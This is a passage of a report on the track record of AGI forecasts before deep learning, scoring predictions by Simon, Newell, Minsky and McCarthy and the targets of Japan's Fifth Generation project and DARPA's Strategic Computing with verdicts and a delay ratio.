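# How accurate AGI builders before deep learning were about their own progress

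## Which projects and which forecasts count

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the range of intellectual work that people can. Researchers have tried to build one since the field of artificial intelligence began in the 1950s, and older writings call the goal "human-level AI", "real AI" or "a fully intelligent machine". *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) recounts that most of the field later settled for programs that match or beat people at one task but cannot carry the skill over to another. A minority kept to the original aim, and many of them told funders, colleagues or the press what their machines would be able to do, often by a stated year.

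People still argue from those statements. In a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) examined the common view that AI researchers have overpromised so often that today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. The strength of that argument depends on the record of past forecasts, which changes a good deal with whose forecasts are included and what counts as a miss.

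### Symbolic and hybrid projects

Symbolic AI programs search or reason over explicit symbols and hand-written rules. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, gave a small example in the late 1950s of a program that works out how to get to the airport. It starts from facts written as formulas, such as at(I, desk) for "I am at my desk" and at(desk, home) for "the desk is at home". Under one rule, anything at a place is also at the larger place around it, so the program can deduce at(I, home). Other rules cover walking and driving. After about two dozen steps, the program reaches do(go(desk, car, walking)), which means "walk from your desk to your car".

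A person has to write down every piece of knowledge in such a program, and anyone can inspect its reasoning. In *Discussion of the Paper*, the printed exchange that followed McCarthy's talk, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked why the traveller should not call a taxi or cancel the flight. He also asked how a machine holding millions of facts would pick out the few that matter. In an answer that symbolic projects went on to test for decades, McCarthy said that the small example already contained all the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them there would make it easy to add complexity.

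A hybrid project combines symbolic reasoning with other methods, such as evolutionary search or small neural networks, in one design. The simplest examples are robots. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) describes several in which one module processes what the camera sees, sometimes with a neural network, and a symbolic planner decides what the robot does next. This division suits the methods, because hand-written rules are good at planning but poor at making sense of a changing scene, while a neural network can learn to cope with the scene but makes step-by-step logic awkward.

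The line between symbolic and hybrid designs is blurred and matters little here. Of the 84 designs that Kotseruba and Tsotsos surveyed, only 34 had been labelled by their own makers, and other surveys disagree about how to classify even the best-known ones. A project's aim matters more, and only a few of the 84 explicitly pursued AGI. This report includes Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, because its founder's plans included dates, although Kotseruba and Tsotsos write that the project makes no claims about general intelligence. The report excludes neural-network projects from the same decades because they belong to the line of work that became deep learning, and brain-simulation projects because they mostly model the brain at too low a level to compare with a list of human abilities.

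The dividing line is about 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Over the next few years, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, became the main way people hoped to reach AGI. A forecast is partly a judgement about a method, so combining the two eras would mix two different track records. The change in outlook was large. In spring 2012, Adams and colleagues, a dozen researchers who wanted to revive the field's original goal, published a list of requirements for an AGI design. The requirement to "realize a symbol system" was near the top, straight after the requirement that new tasks need no reprogramming.

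The cutoff is approximate because older projects continued into the deep learning era. Kotseruba and Tsotsos counted 49 of the 84 projects they surveyed as still active in 2016, and were surprised at how few used deep learning. A project belongs to the earlier era if its design and starting date place it there, though the outcome of its forecasts may come long afterwards.

### Whose forecast, and of what

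In the exchange with Bar-Hillel, McCarthy asked whether "programme" meant a bunch of cards or "a project that you get money for". The old forecasts have the same ambiguity. A project forecast is a builder's prediction of what their own system will do by a given time, while a field forecast is a prediction of what AI in general will do by a given time, whoever builds it.

Muehlhauser collected statements about particular projects and statements about the field as a whole. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. That goal concerned his own laboratory's work, but it is weak evidence of what McCarthy expected, because Moravec was writing in 1988 and a goal is not quite a prediction. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take "20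 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. He did not say who would build it.

Builders' forecasts of their own projects may be no more accurate than their forecasts of the field, even though they know the design, the staff and the budget, because they are about as involved in those projects as anyone can be. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, note that managers are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take, so long as they are not directly involved in it.

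The next distinction is between input targets and capability targets. An input target is a goal for the rules written, the staff hired or the money spent. A capability target is a goal for what the system can do, such as learning by reading. One plan may set both for the same deadline, such as "a million rules by the fifth year" and "able to learn from a newspaper by the fifth year". Armstrong and colleagues separate "grind", where steady work and resources can be trusted to reach the goal, from "insight", where somebody must first have a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable, but nobody has a good way to predict when an insight will come. Writing rules is grind, but the builder does not yet know whether enough rules will produce a machine that can read. A project can therefore meet every input target on schedule and be no nearer to its capability target, so scoring the two together would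 make its forecasts look more accurate than they were.

Many forecasts are also conditional. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, count "if A, then B will happen" as a valid prediction, because a person who believes it expects a different future from one who does not. Every project plan is loosely a conditional forecast, since it implies that carrying out the plan will produce the machine. For scoring, a forecast counts as conditional only if it names its condition, which for AGI projects is usually money.

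When a forecast depends on funding, that condition has to be checked before the outcome. If the money arrived, the forecast period starts on that day. If it never came, the forecast remains untested and gets no verdict. This rule is generous to builders, who can always say afterwards that the money fell short. The condition must therefore be as checkable as the result, such as "with three million dollars a year" rather than "with adequate funding". The rule strongly affects how to judge the forecasts for Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog, a series of projects led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

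Conditions other than funding can also make a forecast hard to judge. Good's guess applied only if somebody built an artificial brain within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. Read strictly, it cannot be wrong before such a brain is built, and if none is built by 2059, it will lapse untested. More recently, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes dates for future AI milestones, admitted in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that it had been unclear whether its earlier dates allowed for governments slowing AI development. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed that they did not. The dates are now explicitly conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible.

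### Five verdicts

Each forecast whose condition came true, or that had none, gets one of five verdicts:

- Met on time: the forecast result came by the date given.
- Met late by the project: the builder's own system got there after the date.
- Met late by others using other methods: somebody else got there after the date, by a different route.
- Not met: the date has passed and nobody has done it.
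- Too vague to score: fair-minded people could not agree on whether it happened.

For a forecast about the whole field, anyone's success counts, and a late success is recorded as "met by others" whatever the method. If a builder gave a range of dates, the deadline is the later date.

Forecasts in this report get no half credit, mainly because half credit hides the details of what happened. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions as hits, partials or misses. Through 2026 it had 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, which is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if each partial earns half a point. For an old AGI project, knowing who reached the goal and how late is more useful than knowing that the forecast was half right.

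Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined old long-range forecasts and found many too vague to judge. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder, because it is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else. But Muehlhauser points out that a vague forecast can still be judged false if it is false on every reasonable reading.

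Rewording a forecast so that it can be marked risks making it better or worse than it was. Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable checkable version, but they insist on starting from the original wording, because people misremember their own predictions as closer to the truth than they were. A builder's later account of what he "really meant" therefore does not change the verdict. Although the inventor Ray Kurzweil liked to be specific, volunteers who marked the predictions in his 1999 book for Armstrong and colleagues chose "impossible to classify" in 11% of their assessments.

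No verdict on a forecast can capture how confident the forecaster was, yet a miss by someone who thought the odds were even is a much smaller error than a miss by someone who was certain. Muehlhauser found that forecasters in long-range exercises seldom said how sure they were. For the early AGI builders, we mostly have only a date and a tone of voice to judge by, and the surviving forecasts may be a biased sample.

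### Right about the field, wrong about the design

A project forecast claims that machines will do a certain task by about a certain time, and that they will do it using the project's design. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, so this report uses a separate verdict when other people succeeded at the task.

Chess is the standard case. Muehlhauser quotes a history by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, according to which the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding the essence of great chess meant understanding the core of human thought. On this view, a champion program would contain principles that could be used elsewhere. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Those who had predicted that a machine would one day play at that level were right, but those who had expected it to embody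 general principles of thought were wrong. As Adams and colleagues observe, Deep Blue could not readily apply its skill to other kinds of problems without substantial reprogramming by people.

Or suppose that a team in 1985 promised good machine translation of newspapers by 1995 from a grammar written by hand, and that neural networks trained on text achieved it a couple of decades after the deadline. The team was right that machines could translate, but badly wrong about what its own grammar could do, which it was supposed to know best. Marking the forecast "met late" would credit the team with somebody else's discovery, but "not met" would be unfair to it, since plenty of critics said at the time that no machine would ever translate well.

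### The delay ratio

This report measures lateness by the delay ratio, which is the time something took divided by the time forecast. A ratio of 1 means the result came on time, and a ratio below 1 means it came early. Suppose a project's founder says in 1980 that its program will learn from textbooks within five years. If the program first does so in 1995, the ratio is 15 ÷ 5 = 3. If it still cannot do so in 2000, the ratio is at least 20 ÷ 5 = 4.

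If a rival reaches the goal in 1995 by another method, the ratio of 3 measures the error in the founder's forecast for the field. It does not apply to the founder's own program, which will never have a final ratio if the project has closed.

The lower limit for an unmet forecast rises as the forecast ages. A ten-year forecast from 1966 that is still unmet in 2026 has a ratio of at least 6. The same forecast made in 2008 can be shown only to have a ratio of at least 1.8, because eighteen years have passed. This difference is not evidence that builders became more realistic. The ratio can also mislead for short forecasts. A one-year forecast that takes three years has the same ratio as a ten-year forecast that takes thirty, but few people would call them equal failures. The ratio is best read alongside the number of years.

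Forecasters now use a measure similar to the delay ratio for predictions that have not yet fallen due. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares events with a published scenario using a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Early in 2026 the group put the pace on measurable quantities at roughly 65%, and later that year it raised its estimate to 70–90%. If the pace stays the same until the end, these figures correspond to delay ratios of about 1.5 and of 1.1 to 1.4. Forecasts from the 1960s don't require that assumption because the years they covered have already passed.

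## What the founders of AI predicted, 1955 to 1973

### One summer at Dartmouth

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a grant application. In August 1955 the Dartmouth mathematician John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could study the subject for two months the next summer. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), they set out to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought existing computers might be too slow and small for some of this, but that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

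In the proposal, the four men expected "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems, and only if a carefully selected group worked on them together for a summer. They did not promise to build a thinking machine by September. Their individual plans were even more cautious. Minsky wanted to design a machine that would build a model of its surroundings and try out actions in the model first, and he hoped to have the design nearly ready for programming by summer 1956. McCarthy wanted to devise a formal language as concise and flexible as English, in which a machine could make conjectures. Rochester wanted a program that showed originality. He thought researchers would probably succeed eventually, either by copying the brain or by working on particular problems, but he could not tell "how many years or generations it would take".

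McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Workshop* half a century later that the foundation gave half the money. The participants came at different times and for different lengths of time, and mostly carried on with their own research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, the stars of the summer, stayed only a few days. McCarthy's own ideas about logic and common sense weren't developed enough to present, and he needed another two years to turn them into a paper.

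The forecast can't be judged right or wrong, because it depended on a group working together for a summer, which did not happen. One of the four aims did advance that August, when a program by Newell, Simon and a colleague proved its first theorem, but they had designed the program before the workshop began.

Armstrong and colleagues judge the proposal more harshly, calling its predictions very wrong because every task in it turned out much harder than the organisers had claimed. That criticism treats a prediction of an advance as a prediction of a solution. Their explanation of why the plan looked reasonable in 1955 is more useful. The organisers had long records of building simple models of complicated problems and improving them until they gave results. Computers were already doing mathematics that only very able people could do, and nothing yet showed that parsing an English sentence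 would be harder. One warning sign was the memory of the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed. It held 73,728 bits, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine was also assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

In 2006, McCarthy gave two explanations for the workshop's disappointing results. In his written account, the main reason was that the participants had their own agendas. At a conference that year, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, he said the main reason was that "AI is harder than we thought". More money and closer teamwork could not have changed that. The workshop did establish AI as a field. McCarthy told a founders' panel that he had not expected this to matter more than the results, according to notes taken by Chao and Aggarwal (2006) for *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*.

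### The programs behind the forecasts

The founders' boldest forecasts came from Simon and Newell, who had working programs. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that the team chose logic partly because Simon owned a copy of the book. Simon worked through the program by hand in December 1955, and it produced its first proof on a computer on 9 August 1956.

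The theorem is number 2.01 in *Principia*, (p → ¬p) → ¬p, which means that a statement that implies its own negation is false. The program works backwards from the theorem and looks for an axiom with a similar shape, such as (p ∨ p) → p, or "if p or p, then p". Replacing p with ¬p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines "a implies b" as "not a, or b", so the program can rewrite ¬p ∨ ¬p as p → ¬p, which gives the theorem.

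Each step is trivial to carry out but hard to choose. At any point the program could combine, modify or break up formulas in many ways, and trying them all would take far too long. So it used heuristics, rules of thumb for picking promising moves, modelled on how people solve problems.

The Logic Theorist could do only logic. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, grew out of a record of one person thinking aloud while working on logic problems in the summer of 1957. In his memoir *Allen Newell*, Simon (1997) recounts that he and Newell found in that record a mechanism they called means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, looks up an action that usually reduces differences of that kind, applies it and repeats. If the goal is to get a piano from the street to the third floor, the difference is height, which a crane can reduce. But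 the crane needs a driver, so finding one becomes a new goal, and the program applies the same procedure to it.

The method was general, but somebody had to describe each new kind of problem to the program, list the possible actions and specify which differences each action reduced. The program could look like most of a general intelligence because a person supplied the missing part, an understanding of the problem. Simon also recalled that the program tended to burrow into "a deep pit of successive subgoals", and that its higher levels had no way to regain control.

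### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He and Newell wrote it together and published it early the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints much of it. Simon argued that most decisions executives face are "ill-structured", meaning that their goals are vague, their variables may be words instead of numbers, and no known procedure solves them. He announced that computers were starting to handle such problems, but warned that successful examples were "still very few".

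Simon listed only a few achievements: the Logic Theorist, a program that had learned to tell the letter A from O, a computer that designed small electric motors, a program that played checkers fairly well, and several rudimentary chess programs. He based four predictions for the next ten years on these and on the speed of recent research. He added that in "a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. That claim has no date, so nobody can score it.

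Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the speech, for a delay ratio of 40 ÷ 10 = 4. In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post written a few months after the match, Sullivan (1997) counted from the printed version of the speech and got 39 years. He also pointed out that no major chess organisation recognised the match as a world championship. That objection is weak, because most people regarded Kasparov as the best player alive and Simon had allowed for rules that kept machines out.

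Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions on special hardware. Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted their chess program of 1957–58 to play the way people do, and according to Laird and Rosenbloom it never did remarkably well. The verdict is therefore "met late by others using other methods". Newell did contribute indirectly to the hardware approach. He had noticed that chess allows only 4,000 to 5,000 different legal moves, and about twenty years later a chance discussion of that number led to a chip that checked all of them in parallel for a chess machine called Hitech.

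Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, which would make the ratio 1.9, but people devised the argument and the computer checked cases. Sullivan preferred the Robbins problem, which dates from the 1930s and had occupied some of the century's great mathematicians. It asks whether a certain short list of axioms is enough to define the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". A program at Argonne National Laboratory proved that it is in 1996, 39 years after the speech, which makes the ratio 3.9.

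As Sullivan noted, the program proved the Robbins theorem but did not discover it, since Robbins had supplied the question. If the prediction requires discovery, it came true later and the ratio is higher. Nobody now doubts that machines can prove important new theorems, so the only dispute is how late the prediction came true. The 1996 proof also did not use Newell and Simon's method. Argonne's software was symbolic, but it worked by automated deduction, and Laird and Rosenbloom stress that the Logic Theorist was an attempt to solve problems as people do and to avoid that kind of theorem proving.

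The music forecast, that critics would accept a computer's compositions as having "considerable aesthetic value", is too vague to score and so has no delay ratio. It doesn't specify how many critics must agree or how much value is considerable. Simon told his audience that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the manner of Palestrina, and that a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting. By a standard not much stricter than that, the prediction had almost come true before he made it. A strict standard would need broad agreement among critics, and people could argue indefinitely about when it was met. Sullivan could think of nothing that matched the forecast and asked the other members of his list for an example.

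Newell and Simon's prediction about psychology was the closest to their own work. They said that within ten years most theories in psychology would be computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) held that a theory of problem solving should predict how someone performs on a given task and explain which processes produce that performance. A running program can do both, and they expected most psychologists to adopt that standard. Sullivan found the outcome hard to assess because psychology is so varied, though he thought computer models of thought were certainly influential by 1997.

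Computer programs have influenced psychology, but that falls well short of "most theories". Even if the prediction's loose wording covers much of the research on memory and reasoning, theories of personality, emotion and group behaviour mostly have nothing to do with programs. The prediction is therefore rated "not met", with a ratio of at least 69 ÷ 10 = 6.9 by 2026. This is the worst score of the four predictions, although it concerns the subject where Simon and Newell had the most influence over the outcome.

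Colleagues noticed the tone at once. In a *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, the mathematician Richard Bellman jokingly advised would-be prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. This is safer because a single machine can refute someone who says machines will never do a thing, while someone who says they will can always ask for more time.

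Simon still defended his predictions in 1998. That September, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to ask him where the chess prediction had appeared. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons if placed in an equivalent position, and added in brackets that some people never seem to learn.

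He did not explain what made the predictions successful. If he meant that machines would eventually do these things, he was right about chess and theorem-proving, and many of his contemporaries would have doubted both. But the speech gave each of the four predictions ten years, and none had clearly come true by 1967. His reasons look no better in hindsight, because he was extrapolating from about two years of results on small, tidy problems to problems that he had just described as a different kind.

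### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's best-known forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote it alone, as a prediction of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser quotes the surrounding passage, in which Simon was estimating what jobs people would hold in twenty years. His answer relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is *relatively* better at it. Suppose a machine does office work at a hundredth of the cost of a person and drives a bulldozer at half the cost. The machine is cheaper at both jobs, but if machines are scarce, it pays to use them in the office and have people drive the bulldozers.

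Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough surroundings, such as in some manual work and in operating earth-moving equipment. He also listed some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI.

The context rules out one common reading, that Simon thought nobody would have a job by 1980. He began one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically", and comparative advantage can leave people with work even when machines are better at everything. The context does less to soften his technical claim. That claim is weaker than a forecast of AGI because Simon wrote of "machines", and a different machine for every job would satisfy it, with no general intelligence in any of them. The forecast still failed. In 1980 no collection of machines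 could do all the work a person can do, and none can in 2026, so the ratio is at least 66 ÷ 20 = 3.3.

Simon's list of what people would keep doing was shrewder than the date he predicted. Armstrong and colleagues say that nobody in 1955 had recognised what was later called Moravec's paradox, that reasoning is easy for computers and moving about in the physical world is hard. Simon recognised part of it five years later, in a passage that hardly anyone quotes.

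A study group for the US Air Force also guessed twenty years. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in the same year that the group did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980.

### Minsky and McCarthy

In 1961 Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Because he said "may", the statement cannot be wrong. If he had said "will", the prediction would have failed by 2016, when he died. The ratio of actual to predicted time would be at least 65 ÷ 55, or about 1.2, which is low because he allowed so much time.

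Minsky was equally careful and hopeful in a panel discussion that year. He doubted that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could be "as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas" if it had more memory, but he thought it possible. He was ready to bet that the 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. He named no year, and John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, replied that these were nice bets but asked how long he would have to wait.

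By 1967 the forecasts were no longer hedged. "Within a generation, I am convinced", Minsky wrote, "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This is the clearest forecast of AGI that any founder published, and one of the few that state the forecaster's confidence. It missed its date on any reasonable reading. If a generation is thirty years, the分date was 1997, when machines such as Deep Blue could play superb chess but could not follow a children's story.

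Whether Minsky's prediction has since come true depends on how strictly one reads "few" and "substantially." If the AI systems of 2026 satisfy it, the ratio is 59 ÷ 30, or about 2, and the credit goes to neural networks that have little in common with the programs Minsky had in mind. If they fall short, the ratio is at least about 2.

There is little evidence of McCarthy's views in the same years beyond Moravec's report of the ten-year goal at Stanford. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were much like those of Simon and Minsky. McCarthy wrote that he had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI at Dartmouth, which supports this guess, but he wrote it fifty years later.

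By the late 1970s McCarthy sounded quite different. A 1977 article quoted him as saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he believed it would take "five to 500 years". In 1978 another article gave the same range for domestic robots. The 1977 forecast can't be proved wrong before 2477. He was in effect refusing to give a date, because he had come to think that the work was mostly insight and only a little grind.

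The histories Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was and to guard against optimistic forecasts. Danny Hillis, later a designer of parallel computers, visited the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974 as a first-year student and found it in "explosive growth". When he joined a few years later, methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems.

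### The interview in *Life*

The most extreme forecast from the period appeared in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that in "three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach also quoted him as saying that the machine would reach genius level a few months later, and that its powers would be incalculable soon after that.

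Minsky immediately denied the quotation and, by several accounts, wrote a long rebuttal, though Muehlhauser could not find a copy. Decades later Minsky said Darrach had made the quotation up. Bertram Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. According to Raphael, Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, although the team was changing computers at the time and had never demonstrated anything for him.

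Other parts of the article are easier to check, and they are inaccurate. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth. The AI historian Daniel Crevier commented that it could barely negotiate a straight corridor.

Minsky's denials are weak evidence, since by the time most people asked him, he had good reason to wish he had not said it. His memory is also unreliable. He recalled holding at the time the "realistic" view that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so dates from 1981. He also recalled telling Stanley Kubrick, who was preparing the film *2001*, that computers in 2001 would speak nicely but not understand very well what they were saying. That fits badly with his 1967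 book, in which he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

But Minsky's 1967 book is also the best evidence against Darrach. In it, Minsky predicted in his own words that the field would succeed within a generation. If Darrach's account is right, Minsky cut that to eight years at most only three years later, with no great breakthrough in between. Darrach also claimed that other researchers commonly said "give us 15 years", but only about a quarter of the computer scientists surveyed two years later expected human-level machines within twenty.

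The Minsky quotation should not count as a forecast, because it rests on one reporter, who got a good deal else wrong, and Minsky rejected it at once. Nobody can rule out that he said something like it over a long conversation. Including it would make the founders' record look noticeably worse, because a forecast of eight years from 1970 would have a ratio of at least 56 ÷ 8 = 7, worse than any of the others.

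### Which quotations can be used

These statements now circulate mostly as one-line quotations, sometimes with small changes. In lecture slides, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2022) dates Simon's "any work" line to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, which moves his deadline from 1980 to 1985. Conversable Economist cuts off the fourth prediction of 1957 after "qualitative statements". The shortened prediction is nearly impossible to fail, because most theories in psychology are qualitative statements.

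| Statement | Where the words come from | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| "A significant advance" in one summer (1955) | The organisers' own proposal | Sound, with its condition |
| Simon and Newell's four predictions (1957) | Their printed speech | Sound, with the end of the fourth |
| Simon, "any work that a man can do" (1960) | His own text | Sound, with the passage on comparative advantage |
| Minsky, machines "may surpass us" (1961) | His own words | Sound, if "may" stays in |
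| Minsky, "within a generation" (1967) | His own book | Sound |
| McCarthy, a fully intelligent machine in a decade (1963) | Moravec, writing in 1988 | Second-hand, and a goal more than a forecast |
| McCarthy, "five to 500 years" (1977) | Press reports | Second-hand, but two reports agree |
| Minsky, "three to eight years" (1970) | Darrach's article in *Life* | Should not be used |

The only well-documented forecasts of human-level machines come from two people, Simon and Minsky. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no indication of how fast their authors expected the field to move. Researchers who expected slow progress, as Shannon seems to have done, may have had less reason to write about it. The surviving quotations are good evidence of what the most confident founders believed, but not of what a typical AI researcher of the 1960s thought.

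## Government programmes with written targets: Japan's Fifth Generation and DARPA's Strategic Computing

Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American military's Strategic Computing were government programmes of the 1980s that aimed at broad machine intelligence, not AGI. This report includes them because their sponsors wrote down the targets, many with dates and numbers, and people outside the project teams reviewed the results. Readers can therefore check the plans line by line, which they can't do with most of what the founders of AI said.

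### Japan's inference machines

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced plans for computers for the 1990s that would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and make decisions. The magazine Creative Computing (1984) reported that the government planned to spend about $450 million over the decade and involve several hundred top scientists. It expected companies to match that sum and perhaps double it.

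The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which ran the project from 1982, described its task more narrowly. *Aim of the Project* describes "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the central function of future computers, and the project's main product as a prototype due by its end. The researchers would program the prototype in logic, which means that a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the machine answers a question by searching for a chain of rules that proves the answer. Deriving "I am at home" in McCarthy's airport example takes one inference. A hard question may need many, and most of the chains the machine tries don't prove an answer, so ICOT wanted machines with many processors that could follow several chains at once.

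The designers guessed that fast inference over a large store of facts would produce the abilities announced in 1981. ICOT put most of its effort into speed, building machines that ran logic programs and searched databases quickly. The official name for the goal, "knowledge information processing", made it easy to shift from those abilities to speed, because it suggested AI without committing anybody to a particular performance. The final stage also grew to four years, according to KubeDojo's online history *The Japanese Threat*.

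The Fifth Generation project did not run short of public money. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, close to the original figure. The project employed around 100 young engineers, which seems far fewer than several hundred top scientists, though the two numbers may not refer to the same group of people.

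ICOT built its parallel machines. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, describes the final system as the world's fastest and largest computer for knowledge processing, though few other computers of that kind existed. In June 1992 ICOT invited outside researchers to evaluate the work. One of them, the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, judged that the project had "fully achieved" the two goals he had recorded in a report ten years earlier, which were to develop integrated systems suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade and to raise Japan's prestige (Shapiro, 1992).

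A few lines later Shapiro was much less happy. He and others who believed in logic programming had hoped that within ten years its superiority would be proven beyond doubt and commercial uses would be well under way. Neither had happened. ICOT's applications showed that the approach was practical, but ICOT had developed them in an artificial setting rather than among people who needed them. The Japanese government had recently decided to make the software free to everyone, but Shapiro warned that it would die out without further support from ICOT. JIPDEC, a Japanese computing body, set aside two years from April 1993 to spread the technology.

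Shapiro was a sympathetic reviewer, and his favourable verdict depends on which version of the goals is used. The prototype is rated "met on time". The machines announced in 1981 did not exist in 1992 or in 1999. General-purpose chatbots could handle conversation, speech and pictures by about 2023, 42 years after the announcement. If the deadline is the end of the 1990s, the forecast was 18 years, which gives a delay ratio of 2.3. This goal is rated "met late by others using other methods", because those chatbots run on neural networks, not logic programs.

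### How DARPA's targets became so exact

The Japanese announcement alarmed Americans and helped several projects, including Cyc, get funding. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-shot research for the Pentagon, published its response, *Strategic Computing*, in October 1983. The plan covered roughly ten years of work, and DARPA estimated that the first five would cost $600 million.

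In *Strategic Computing* (2002), their history of the programme, Roland and Shiman trace its precise targets to a disagreement between Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director. Kahn wanted to fund basic technology and see where it led. Cooper needed something that Congress and the generals would support, and he insisted on three military products. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn thought that naming applications in advance was more or less futile. Cooper won, so the most detailed forecasts in this record were written partly to win support. Computer scientists outside DARPA welcomed the money but doubted the claims.

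The most ambitious planned product was a driverless reconnaissance vehicle. It would cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h, choosing its own route and avoiding obstacles, and report what it found. DARPA's planners estimated the hardware and software it would need by scaling up from laboratory experiments. Navigation would need about 6,500 rules firing at 7,000 a second, when existing systems averaged 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 a second. Vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, against 30 to 40 million for the most powerful conventional computers. All the computing equipment had to fit into 15 cubic feet at most and draw less than a kilowatt. The planners knew that existing robots were far slower than the vehicle would have to be. In one university experiment, a robot rolling down a corridor needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre.

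Such arithmetic works only if researchers already have roughly the right programs and lack only speed. The researchers were less sure. Clint Kelly, who managed the vehicle for DARPA, asked experienced vision researchers what milestones were reasonable. He found their answers far too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, and agreed with him on a compromise schedule that they still considered too hard, though he thought it too easy.

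### A vehicle that passed its tests

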